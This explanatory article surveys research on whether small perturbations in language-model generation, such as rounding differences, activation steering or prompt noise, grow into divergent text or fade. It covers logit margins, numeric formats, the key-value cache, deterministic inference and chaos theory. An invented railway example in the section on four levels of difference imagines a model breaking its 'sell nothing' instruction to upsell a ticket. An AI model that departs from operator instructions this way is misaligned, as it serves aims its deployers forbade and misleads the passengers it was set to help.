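# Do small perturbations early in a language model's generation grow or fade out?

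## How generation feeds on its own output

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the whole text so far as input for each new token. A change early in a text can therefore in principle affect everything after it. Researchers study this by making a perturbation, which is a small change to a run (in numerical precision, internal activations, a token or an instruction), and comparing the result with an unchanged run. The difference sometimes grows until the two texts share almost nothing, and sometimes disappears within a few sentences. Quite often, the wording diverges completely while the answer, persona or goal stays the same.

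In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reported giving a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, under settings that should produce the same text every time. The only source of variation was tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic. The first 102 tokens were identical in all the runs. Then, in stating Feynman's place of birth, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". By the thousandth token there were 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. At most eight of those texts could have come from the "New York City" runs, so most of the splitting happened later, among runs that had all continued with "Queens, New York".

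Queens is a borough of New York City, so all 1,000 runs named the same city as Feynman's birthplace.

### The generation loop

The model first processes the prompt (prefill) and then produces the response token by token (decoding). Each token enters as a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds an update to the vector, and the vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state there. From the final hidden state of the last token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. For a token w with logit z(w),

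p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. Software then either draws the next token at random with these probabilities, which is sampling, or always takes the most probable one, which is greedy decoding. It appends the token to the text, and the loop starts again. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this feedback step as s(n+1) = (s(n), y(n+1)): the new context is the old context plus the new token y.

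Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 0.1. This gap between the most probable token and the next most probable is called the logit margin. The leading token has a probability of about 52% at temperature 1, about 73% at temperature 0.1, and more than 99.99% at temperature 0.01. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to zero, where the leading token is always chosen. Changing one logit by 0.02 hardly matters in any of these cases. Raising the second token's logit by 0.11 changes which token greedy decoding picks, but at temperature 1 it shifts the probabilities by only about three percentage points. A small internal change therefore has no effect on the greedy choice until it is large enough to reverse the margin, at which point a different token is chosen.

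Tokens influence one another inside the model only through attention. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes attention in terms of three vectors, a query, a key and a value, which the model computes for each token at each attention layer. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values using those weights. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of the whole text at every step, the system stores them in the key-value cache, which grows with every token of prompt and response. The cache is separate from the model's learned weights, which do not change during generation (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026).

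### Two routes to later tokens

A perturbation spreads most obviously through the text, because every step after a changed token has a different input. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model working out who the British head of state is. It answers Queen Elizabeth if it has written that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it has written 2024. They also expected most probable substitutions to alter only surface features, but how often that holds is an empirical question.

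The other route is the cache, which can carry a difference forward while the two texts are still word for word the same. The model computes each cached key and value from a hidden state that already contains information from earlier tokens, plus the effects of any changes someone has made to the activations. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains models to write notes that stand in for blocks of their own earlier text, gives an idea of how much information the cache can hold beyond the words themselves. The researchers planted a five-digit passcode in a block, then trained a small classifier to read the digits from the cached states of the note that followed. The note's wording had nothing to do with the passcode, yet the classifier recovered the digits with 60–70% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

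Information in the cache need not affect what the model writes next. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) includes a small test of whether it does. An edit inside the network, made while the model processed the prompt, changed the number it wrote from 17 to 15. Both runs began with the digit 1, and the edit was no longer active when the model processed that digit, so the difference had to reach the next digit through the cache. Putting cached states from the unedited run into the edited one restored 17. On another prompt, held back for testing, the same manipulation shifted the scores too little to change any token, and every continuation remained 17.

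Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the two routes on a larger scale. They had models write passages about two "zones" with meaningless labels. During the passages about one zone, they added a vector for positive or negative feeling to the hidden states (activation steering). They then turned the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. Models tended to favour the zone with the more positive steering. To see how much of this effect came from the text, they fed the same transcript through the model again without steering, which rebuilds the cache from the text alone. Part of the effect remained, so that part came through the text. Keeping the original cache added a further effect, even though the visible tokens were the same.

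In a second version, the researchers kept the vector from affecting choices through the text. The model wrote all passages without steering, and the researchers applied the vector only while rebuilding the cache. Choices still shifted in proportion to the vector's strength, and random vectors of the same size had much less effect. The effect was robust in five of the seven open-weight models. This isn't evidence about rounding errors, because the researchers set the vector's maximum strength at about the highest level that still left the text coherent.

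Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied very small perturbations in *Chaos in reason*. They slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt and compared pairs of runs from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model using greedy decoding. In roughly 90% of pairs, the texts stayed identical for a while and only the hidden states differed, with the difference sometimes even shrinking. Then one token differed, and the runs separated quickly. The researchers call the number of tokens before that point the first-divergence time.

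They also restricted attention to a window of recent tokens. With some intermediate window sizes, the runs never diverged, because identical new tokens filled the window and the altered prompt fell outside it. Information can still persist after it leaves the window. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), models with a rolling cache could retrieve a code after the system had deleted the code's own entries, because the remaining entries carried enough of its effects. Perhaps the two results differ because a code leaves a much stronger trace than a change of one part in ten thousand, but neither experiment tests that directly.

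The cache route also makes some comparisons hard to interpret. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows pairs of greedy solutions to school maths problems that split at one token, such as a comma after "There are 4 friends", and then reach different answers. But the two runs also differed in an internal setting that stayed changed throughout, so we can't tell from the texts whether the comma led to the different answer or the setting kept affecting the solution after the split.

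### Four levels of difference

Runs can diverge in at least four ways. They can differ in their internal numbers (hidden states, logits or cached values), their wording, their outcome (the final answer or decision), or their conduct (the persona the model keeps to or the goal it works towards, usually over many turns).

In an invented example, a railway company deploys a model with the instruction to answer timetable questions and sell nothing. A passenger asks whether a train that leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes will arrive before 16:00. In the unchanged run, the model writes, "It arrives at 15:45, so yes." Here is how four other runs compare with it.

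| Other run | Internal numbers | Wording | Answer | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence, with slightly different rounding | differ | same | same | same |
| "Yes, 95 minutes after 14:10 is 15:45." | differ | differs | same | same |
| "It arrives at 16:05, so no." | differ | differs | differs | same |
| "Yes, at 15:45. Would you like to buy a first-class upgrade?" | differ | differs | same | differs |

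The last row shows that a run can change at one level without changing at the level before it. A run can depart from its instructions and still get the answer right, so checking answers will not detect a change in conduct. A large difference in wording also implies little about the levels to its right. Each level is measured differently. Internal numbers are compared by the distance between vectors, wording by the first-divergence time, outcomes by the share of answers that change, and conduct usually by some rating of behaviour across a conversation or task.

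### Divergence of runs and shift of distribution

Sampling makes the effect of a perturbation harder to measure. Two runs of the same prompt at temperature 1 will usually diverge within a few words, even with no perturbation. A researcher who changes one word, reruns the model once and gets a different text has therefore learned very little about the effect of that change. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) make this point formally in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. Each output is one draw from a distribution, so the comparison should be between the distributions with and without the perturbation.

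Here, a perturbation has a lasting effect only if it changes the distribution of what follows. Suppose 100 unchanged runs answer "yes" 80 times, and 100 perturbed runs also answer "yes" 80 times. Even if all 200 texts differ, these samples give no sign that the perturbation affected the answer. If the perturbed runs had answered "yes" only 40 times, there would be an effect, even though we couldn't identify any single run that the perturbation had changed.

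Rauba and colleagues test for this by sampling the same number of responses to each version of the prompt. They measure how similar the original prompt's responses are to each other, then how similar they are to the perturbed prompt's responses. They then reshuffle the responses between the two groups to see how large a gap chance would produce. Their similarity measure is meant to treat "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as nearly the same response. A null result therefore covers only differences the measure can detect, and two sets of responses could match in meaning but still differ in tone.

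An effect larger than chance also doesn't show that the *content* of a perturbation mattered. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result alone is not enough to show gender bias. The same method did find a clear gender bias in a separate test on occupational biographies. They also warn against counting only changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, "yes" is still the most probable answer, so this count would miss the change.

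With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding produces one text per prompt, so any difference between the original and perturbed outputs must come from the perturbation. Measuring the typical size and direction of the divergence still requires many runs, for instance with many small perturbations of one prompt, as in the experiments of Jaca and colleagues.

### Exponents, attractors and restoring forces

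The vocabulary for growing and fading differences comes from the study of dynamical systems, meaning systems whose present state determines the next one by a fixed rule. Let d(t) be the difference between two nearby trajectories after t steps. If it grows or shrinks at a steady average rate λ, then

|d(t)| = |d(0)| exp(λt),

and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that nearby trajectories separate, a negative one that they converge. The weather is the familiar example of separation: two almost identical atmospheres soon have different storms. With λ = 0.1 per step, a difference of one millionth reaches size one after about 138 steps. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller buys only 69 more, which is why better measurements extend a forecast so slowly. With λ = −0.1 the difference would instead halve about every seven steps.

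An attractor is a state, cycle or region that trajectories from many starting points end up in and tend to return to. For example, a marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. A restoring force is a pull back towards the usual level that gets stronger as the displacement grows. If it removes a fifth of the remaining displacement at each step, about 11% is left after ten steps. Without this pull, the displacement persists, and random disturbances can increase it.

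These ideas only partly fit text generation. An exponent describes small differences that grow smoothly, but tokens are discrete, so two different texts must differ by at least one whole token. Jaca and colleagues found that hidden states separated in jumps where the tokens differed, and concluded that this prevents a robust overall estimate of the exponent. Distances between hidden states also have an upper bound, so exponential growth could describe only an early phase.

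The growing context is a deeper problem for the comparison with marbles in a bowl. Two marbles that reach the bottom are in the same state, wherever they started. But the state of a generation run is its entire context, so two runs that differ in their fifth word still differ in it after ten thousand words, however similar their recent text has become, and the model may attend to that word at any time. A single run also never returns to an earlier state, because its context keeps growing. Farid therefore treats statements about loops and attractors in generation as applying only to recent tokens.

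Chaos theory applies properly to a modified form of generation. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) kept the prompt and the window fixed and fed the model a probability-weighted average of all its possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. The state is then continuous and of constant size, so it can settle into repeating cycles or behave chaotically, and one can compute its Lyapunov exponents. Jones states explicitly that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system.

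## How a rounding difference changes a word

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. This causes the rounding differences behind the 80 versions of the Feynman answer.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, just over half that spacing, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.0. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

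### Why the order changes

Each number inside a language model is typically the sum of thousands of products. The graphics processor (GPU) calculates these sums with small programs called kernels, which divide the work among many cores. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums, but when it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. The batch size can therefore change the order in which the products are added.

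Thinking Machines found that outputs vary mostly because the batch size changes with how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control. A common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but this is mostly wrong for text generation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit.

In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran a single prompt and got different texts even with nothing else in the batch, until they disabled one software library's attention routine. At token 280, one logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. When they tested five models with ordinary batching and changed only the other requests in the batch, about 53% of pairs of runs produced identical text.

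### How a margin can vanish

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with a fixed number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore grow with the size of the numbers. After the leading digit, BF16 keeps 7 binary digits, FP16 (another 16-bit format) keeps 10, and FP32 keeps 23. Between 16 and 32, the gap is 16 divided by two to the power of the number of digits. Suppose that the top two logits are 20.30 and 20.25:

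| Format | Gap between 16 and 32 | 20.30 becomes | 20.25 becomes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.125 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 0 |
| FP16 | about 0.016 | 20.297 | 20.25 | 0.047 |
| FP32 | about 0.000002 | 20.30 | 20.25 | 0.05 |

The margin of 0.05 disappears only in BF16, where the software must break the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If an earlier rounding difference moves the second logit up by one step, the second token's logit is higher by 0.125. The other formats can also reverse a ranking, because errors build up in the layers before the logits, but their errors are usually smaller.

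Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs split. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have". These probabilities imply a logit margin of 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. The difference between the two margins is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32. Qi and colleagues recorded a change of the same size at token 280.

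### How often the text changes

Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One model they tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the settings was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32.

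Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points, even though the texts diverged on more than 90% of problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Longer texts contain more tokens at which a near-tie can occur, and accuracy varied less for models that don't write out long reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation on AIME'24 in BF16 was 1.71 points.

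In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. In their main setting, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) answered 100 school maths problems in up to 256 tokens each. The two formats produced identical text, token for token, on 41% of problems and the same final number on 58%.

Repeated BF16 runs were always identical, and switching on the software's determinism settings made no difference, so random variation between runs didn't cause the differences. Agreement was 100% when both runs used FP32 throughout. With the model's weights stored in the two 16-bit formats but all arithmetic done in FP32, agreement was 88%, which suggests that rounding the weights was enough by itself to change the other 12%.

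Their check on kernel choice is less convincing. They ran the same BF16 weights with BF16 and FP32 arithmetic and found 42% agreement, almost the same as in the main comparison. They conclude that the cause is rounding, not the use of different kernels for different formats. But this comparison also changed the kernels, so it can't separate the two. It does show that the texts can diverge even when the stored weights are identical.

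Errors in the hidden states were about as large in problems where the texts agreed as in those where they diverged, but the margin between the top two tokens was very different. In 30 of the 59 diverging problems, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the texts split. At comparable points in the agreeing problems, the median margin was about 5.9.

A partial fix is therefore to recalculate the logits in FP32 only when the margin is below 0.001. This adds little computation, since it happens at about 1% of tokens, and it raised agreement from 41% to 63%. Recalculating the logits at every token raised agreement slightly less, to 60%, because it also changed scores at steps that had been safe. In the other 29 diverging problems, the margin was above 0.001 where the outputs split, so the fix didn't apply. The gain disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

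### When rounding noise matters

For a rounding error to change the greedy choice, it has to affect the leading tokens differently. Let z(v) be the logit of token v and e(v) the error in it. Du and colleagues state the exact condition for token v to overtake the leader w:

e(v) − e(w) > z(w) − z(v).

An error that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the runner-up overtakes a leader with margin m with probability Φ(−m/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Du and colleagues found that BF16 and FP16 logits typically differed by about 0.026. With σ = 0.026, the probability is about 39% for a margin of 0.01 and 9% for a margin of 0.05, but less than one in ten million for a margin of 0.2.

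These figures are only a rough guide. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, tested the formula on random matrices by comparing an input's result when processed alone with its result in a batch of 16. The formula predicted that the largest output would change in 1.36% of BF16 trials, but it never changed in 10,000 trials. Yashwanth attributes this to correlated errors in different outputs, which partly cancel. However, the reported correlations average less than 0.001 per pair of outputs, which seems too weak to explain the result. The largest output does change in real language models, so the test mainly shows that the formula can overestimate how often this happens.

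Sampling depends on the probabilities themselves, so noise can change which word is chosen even without a near-tie. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times while varying the other requests processed alongside them, and compared token probabilities only up to the first point where any of the texts diverged. The noise in the logits was about the same size everywhere, but it changed probabilities significantly for tokens between about 0.1 and 0.9, and much less for those near 0 or 1. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and on four kinds of processor.

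Under softmax with two candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes the leading token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.02, a probability of 50% changes by half a percentage point, but a probability of 99% changes by only 0.02 points. Greedy decoding is vulnerable over a much narrower range. A token with a probability of 80% is at least 1.39 logits ahead of its nearest rival, which is far more than the rounding errors in these studies.

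The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. The results might differ because Fu and colleagues changed the other requests in a batch of fixed size, whereas Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs.

Rounding can also erase a perturbation. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers that represent a prompt by different amounts and measured the final hidden state after a single pass through the model. When the change was small enough (below roughly 10⁻¹⁰ in one FP32 test), rounding removed it and the hidden state was identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger changes made the hidden state jump by an amount that depended mostly on rounding. With much larger changes, around 0.1, the input change affected the result more than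 rounding did, and changes in different directions had clearly different effects. A more precise format moved the boundaries between these three regimes towards smaller changes, but all three remained.

The researchers call the middle regime chaotic, but the jumps are rarely large enough to change which token the model chooses. When they made such changes to 100 harmful requests given to Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state moved by at most about 0.0001, and the average margin stayed at 0.6175. Tiny changes did affect the choice when they adjusted the input "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were nearly tied. Across a grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸ in each direction, neighbouring points had different winning tokens about 16% of the time.

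### The Token Constraint Bound

The change in the hidden state needed to reverse the choice depends on the top two tokens' vectors as well as the margin between their logits. Each logit is the dot product of the final hidden state h and a fixed vector w(v) for that token. The smallest change to h that makes the top two logits equal therefore has length m/‖w(1) − w(2)‖, where m is the margin. For the same margin, reversing the choice takes a larger change when the two vectors are closer together.

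Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a related measure, the Token Constraint Bound:

δ = ε / √( Σ p(v)² ‖w(v) − μ‖² ),

where p(v) is the probability of token v, μ is the average of all the token vectors weighted by probability, and ε is the largest acceptable change in the probabilities. To a first approximation, any change to the hidden state shorter than δ keeps the change in the probabilities within ε. The square root measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the hidden state, so greater sensitivity means a smaller bound.

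With only two tokens, whose vectors are a distance D apart, the bound simplifies to δ = ε/(√2 p(1 − p)D). It is about 25 times as large when the leading token has a probability of 99% as when the tokens are tied at 50%. The bound is still positive at a tie, even though an arbitrarily small change can then reverse the greedy choice, because it limits how much the whole distribution changes, not whether the top token changes.

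In Liu and colleagues' results, the bound tended to rise with the margin for confident predictions (a correlation of 0.62). Across a more varied set of prompts, it tended to fall as the margin rose (−0.40), because the bound is also high when probability is spread thinly over many tokens. The margin is probably the better predictor of greedy flips. A high bound also doesn't mean the prediction is correct. On one maths problem, adding the clarification "7 days" raised the bound from 8 to 47 and lowered accuracy from 100% to zero.

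### How long sampled runs agree

Two sampled runs can stay together for a while if they use the same random numbers. Suppose that their next-token distributions are p and q. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|.

The two distributions overlap by Σ min(p(v), q(v)), which equals 1 − d, where d is the distance between them. If the two runs share randomness in the best possible way, called an optimal coupling, they choose the same token with probability 1 − d. For example, if one run gives "yes" a probability of 60% and the other gives it 59%, with "no" taking the rest, then d is 0.01 and the runs can choose the same word 99% of the time.

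While the texts are identical, the same reasoning applies at each step. If the distance at step t is d(t), whatever the text so far, the probability that the runs still agree after n tokens is

(1 − d(1)) × (1 − d(2)) × … × (1 − d(n)).

If the distance is 0.001 at every step, the share of pairs that have not split after 1,000 tokens is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Half of the pairs have split by token 693. When the distances are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum. Twenty uncertain tokens with a distance of 0.05 and 980 with a distance of zero give nearly the same figure, 36%. This second case is closer to what Fu and colleagues observed, since the noise hardly affects most tokens.

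An optimal coupling requires knowing both distributions, but two separate servers can share only the random numbers. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) analyses this case. Weighted MinHash produces the same token on both servers with probability (1 − d)/(1 + d), and Gumbel sampling always does at least as well. With either method, at least 13.5% of pairs in the example with a distance of 0.001 still agree after 1,000 tokens.

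Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem in each of six settings. Average accuracy varied little across the settings, with a standard deviation below 0.9 percentage points for every model and format. The model whose greedy accuracy had varied by 9.15 points had a standard deviation of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, so there was no sign that the lower precision of BF16 made average accuracy less stable.

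### What deterministic inference fixes

A system with deterministic inference always returns the same text for the same prompt. Thinking Machines achieved this with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. *CoRun* (2026) defines batch invariance more fully, requiring that a request get the same output regardless of what the other requests are and its position among them.

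The fixed order slows processing because it rules out some of the fastest ways to divide the work. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds normally. SGLang, a program for serving language models, now has a deterministic mode that builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring determinism can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56%.

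Qi and colleagues kept the ordinary kernels but fixed the batch size and the space each request takes up in the batch. This made outputs identical in all their tests. In vLLM, another serving program, it added about 5–7% to the processing time, while batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it. The guarantee holds only for one particular setup, and a different type of GPU could still change the text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out a similar limit of batch-invariant kernels, which don't keep outputs the same when the number of GPUs sharing a model changes.

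None of these methods makes a model less sensitive to a change in its *input*. With the earlier logits of 20.30 and 20.25, a deterministic system will choose the same token every time it receives that prompt. If an extra space in the prompt raises the second logit by 0.1, the same system will choose the other token every time. FP32 wouldn't prevent this, because the change is larger than the true margin. No choice of kernel would remove the differences that Jaca and colleagues deliberately introduced into their prompts.

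Repeatability can also hide how close a choice was, since a token that wins by 0.05 appears as consistently as one that wins by 5. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers, when computing power allows, and reporting the average with error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32.

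## Whether text generation is chaotic

Deterministic inference makes a model's output repeatable, but a repeatable system can still be extremely sensitive to its input. Chaos is one form of this sensitivity, and several researchers have applied the term to language models. A chaotic system is deterministic, and its state stays within a bounded region without settling into a repeating cycle. States that start arbitrarily close together separate exponentially, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive.

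Exponential separation alone does not make a system chaotic. Two savings accounts that start a penny apart and earn 5% interest separate exponentially, but both just keep growing. A chaotic system must also be sensitive to small changes at almost every starting point. For a ball dropped on a roof, a tiny change in where it lands matters greatly only near the ridge, where it can decide which side the ball rolls down. A near-tie between two tokens resembles the ridge, so the main question for language models is whether small differences grow everywhere or matter only at near-ties.

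Greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic is deterministic, but sampling adds random draws, which can separate two runs even if nothing amplifies small differences. Whether generation is bounded is harder to judge. Each layer rescales its input, which keeps the numbers in a limited range, but the full state of a run is its context, which keeps growing. If the context were limited to a fixed number of recent tokens, greedy decoding would have finitely many possible states. It would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from there, so it could not be chaotic in the strict sense. This hardly matters in practice, because the repetition could begin long after any real run ends. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and a window of 3,096, the number of possible states has about 16,000 digits. Weather simulations on digital computers also have finitely many states, so they can't be strictly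 chaotic either.

### A hidden difference, then a jump

Jaca and colleagues tested whether nearly identical runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separate exponentially, using prompts such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added a random vector of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the numbers representing the prompt. A much smaller change would have been lost in FP16 rounding errors, and a much larger one could have changed the first token. They measured the distance between the two runs' hidden states at each token. In a textbook chaotic system, the logarithm of this distance rises linearly with slope λ until the distance reaches its maximum.

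About 90% of pairs instead followed the pattern described earlier, in which the hidden states differed only slightly until the first different token, and then the difference jumped. Exponential curves generally fitted this pattern poorly, and the exponent could even be negative before the jump. The other 10% of pairs were irregular. The researchers tracked these distances in only one model.

The jump is weak evidence of chaos, because a hidden state depends strongly on the current word. The states for "Queens" and "New" would be far apart even in a model that damped every small difference. Vectors representing whole sentences separated more gradually, which the researchers attribute to averaging over many tokens.

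Runs also tend to stay apart after they split. Luo and Yu studied what happens when software deletes part of the key-value cache to save memory (*Divergence Timing and Cumulative Disagreement under KV-Cache Eviction*, 2026). They divided the expected share of mismatched tokens into the first mismatch and everything after it, which equals the time spent after the split multiplied by the mismatch rate during that time. In an exploratory analysis of 288 documents, the time spent after the split accounted for 85–90% of four gaps in overall disagreement. Gentler deletion therefore helped mainly by delaying or preventing the split, and did much less to keep the texts similar afterwards.

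### What the layers do to a perturbation

Jaca and colleagues also examined the parts of a layer separately. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. Normalization rescales the input to each of these parts, and a residual connection adds the part's output to the vector that came in. For each part, the researchers calculated the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that shows how any small change in the input affects the output, and used it to find the largest factor by which the part can stretch a perturbation.

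Attention computes a weighted average, and a perturbation can change either the values being averaged or their weights. If each value is off by 0.1, the average is off by at most 0.1, but changing the weights can have a larger effect because it shifts attention towards tokens with very different values. At every layer, attention could enlarge some perturbations, and the largest factor by which it could do so grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The feed-forward network could also enlarge perturbations at every layer, and after the first few layers it did so even for a perturbation in an average direction.

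Normalization can shrink or remove a perturbation. The vectors (3, 4) and (3.3, 4.4) point in the same direction, so normalization makes them identical. A perturbation in another direction survives, but normalization shrinks it if the vector has become large. The residual connection bypasses these steps and carries the original perturbation forward, including the part that normalization removed.

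In the complete model, a perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. Doubling the initial perturbation roughly doubled its size in the middle layers. Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, behaved the same way.

Farid measured how training affects this stretching in small models. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, training made the individual layers much more sensitive, but the growth rate for the whole stack rose only from 0.45 to 0.58 per layer. At 0.58 per layer, a perturbation in the most sensitive direction becomes about 1,000 times as large by the last layer. The factor would have been in the tens of trillions if each layer's most stretched direction had lined up with the next layer's, but training made these directions less aligned.

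Some work uses "chaotic" to describe how small differences grow across a model's layers. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for the layers of a single pass, and the chaotic regime that Islam and colleagues found in rounding errors also concerns a single pass. Strong growth across the layers makes the next token's scores sensitive to small changes. But a pass ends after a fixed number of layers, so this doesn't show that differences keep growing as the text gets longer.

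While the text stays the same, a transformer's structure prevents a hidden difference from compounding with every token. Each layer processes a token using information about earlier tokens from the layer below, so a perturbation passes through each layer only once on any route from the prompt to the newest token. In the model that Jaca and colleagues used, that means 28 layers, however many tokens the model has written. A longer text adds routes, but none of them passes through more layers. The perturbation can go back through the whole stack only if it changes a token, which helps explain why the measured exponent could be negative until the texts split.

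### What the attention window shows

To test the role of attention, Jaca and colleagues let each token attend to only a limited number of recent tokens. With a window of one, each token could attend only to itself, so the perturbation could not spread. With very small windows, the runs diverged almost immediately, apparently because the few tokens in the window had all been perturbed. With intermediate windows, the runs did not diverge during the experiment, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window. With large windows, they diverged late.

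Traces of the prompt can remain in the cache after that, but each layer carries information forward by less than one window. With a 16-token window and 28 layers, for example, every trace would be gone after about 420 identical tokens, and both runs would be in the same state from then on.

In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, two slightly different states keep separating long after the original disturbance has gone. In the model, the difference lasted only while the altered prompt could still influence new tokens, unless the difference changed a generated token before then.

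Jaca and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that attention drives chaotic growth. It shows that attention carries the perturbation forward, which is expected because no other part of a transformer can move information between tokens. It doesn't show that the perturbation *grows* from one token to the next. The exact effect of window size depended on the size of the perturbation, though a second model behaved similarly.

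### Exponential growth or near-ties

The first-divergence time doesn't show whether generation is chaotic either. Jaca and colleagues treat it as similar to a Lyapunov time, the typical time over which a small error grows, so that earlier divergence means stronger chaos. But two runs can also diverge while the hidden difference between them stays the same size, if the margin is small enough.

The two explanations differ in how much a smaller perturbation should delay the split. Suppose two runs typically split after 62 tokens. If differences grow exponentially at λ = 0.1 per token, making the perturbation ten times smaller delays the split by ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 tokens, to token 85. If the difference stays the same size, each token is about ten times less likely to have a small enough margin, and the typical split moves to around token 620. Jaca and colleagues varied the perturbation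 by only a factor of two in these runs, which is too little to tell the explanations apart.

Rounding errors allow a test over a wider range of perturbation sizes. FP32 rounds 65,536 times more finely than BF16. With λ = 0.1, this should delay divergence by only about 111 tokens, which is short compared with a reasoning model's long chain of thought. But in tests by Yuan and colleagues, the share of maths problems on which such a model's texts diverged fell from more than 90% in BF16 to 2.2% in FP32. Steady exponential growth at that rate would have made far more of the FP32 texts diverge. The comparison isn't perfect, because rounding adds new errors at every token, whereas Jaca and colleagues perturbed each run once.

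Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, provide more direct evidence for near-ties. They ran Qwen3-0.6B with greedy decoding, either producing one token per pass or checking several guessed tokens per pass, a common way to speed up generation. The two methods would give the same text in exact arithmetic. With BF16 rounding, 32% of 150 responses had split by token 64 and 60% by token 128. A constant chance of splitting at each token would give 54% by token 128, fairly close to the observed 60%. Across this test and two others like it, all 296 first differences occurred where the margin was at most 0.375, although only 10.9% of positions had such small margins.

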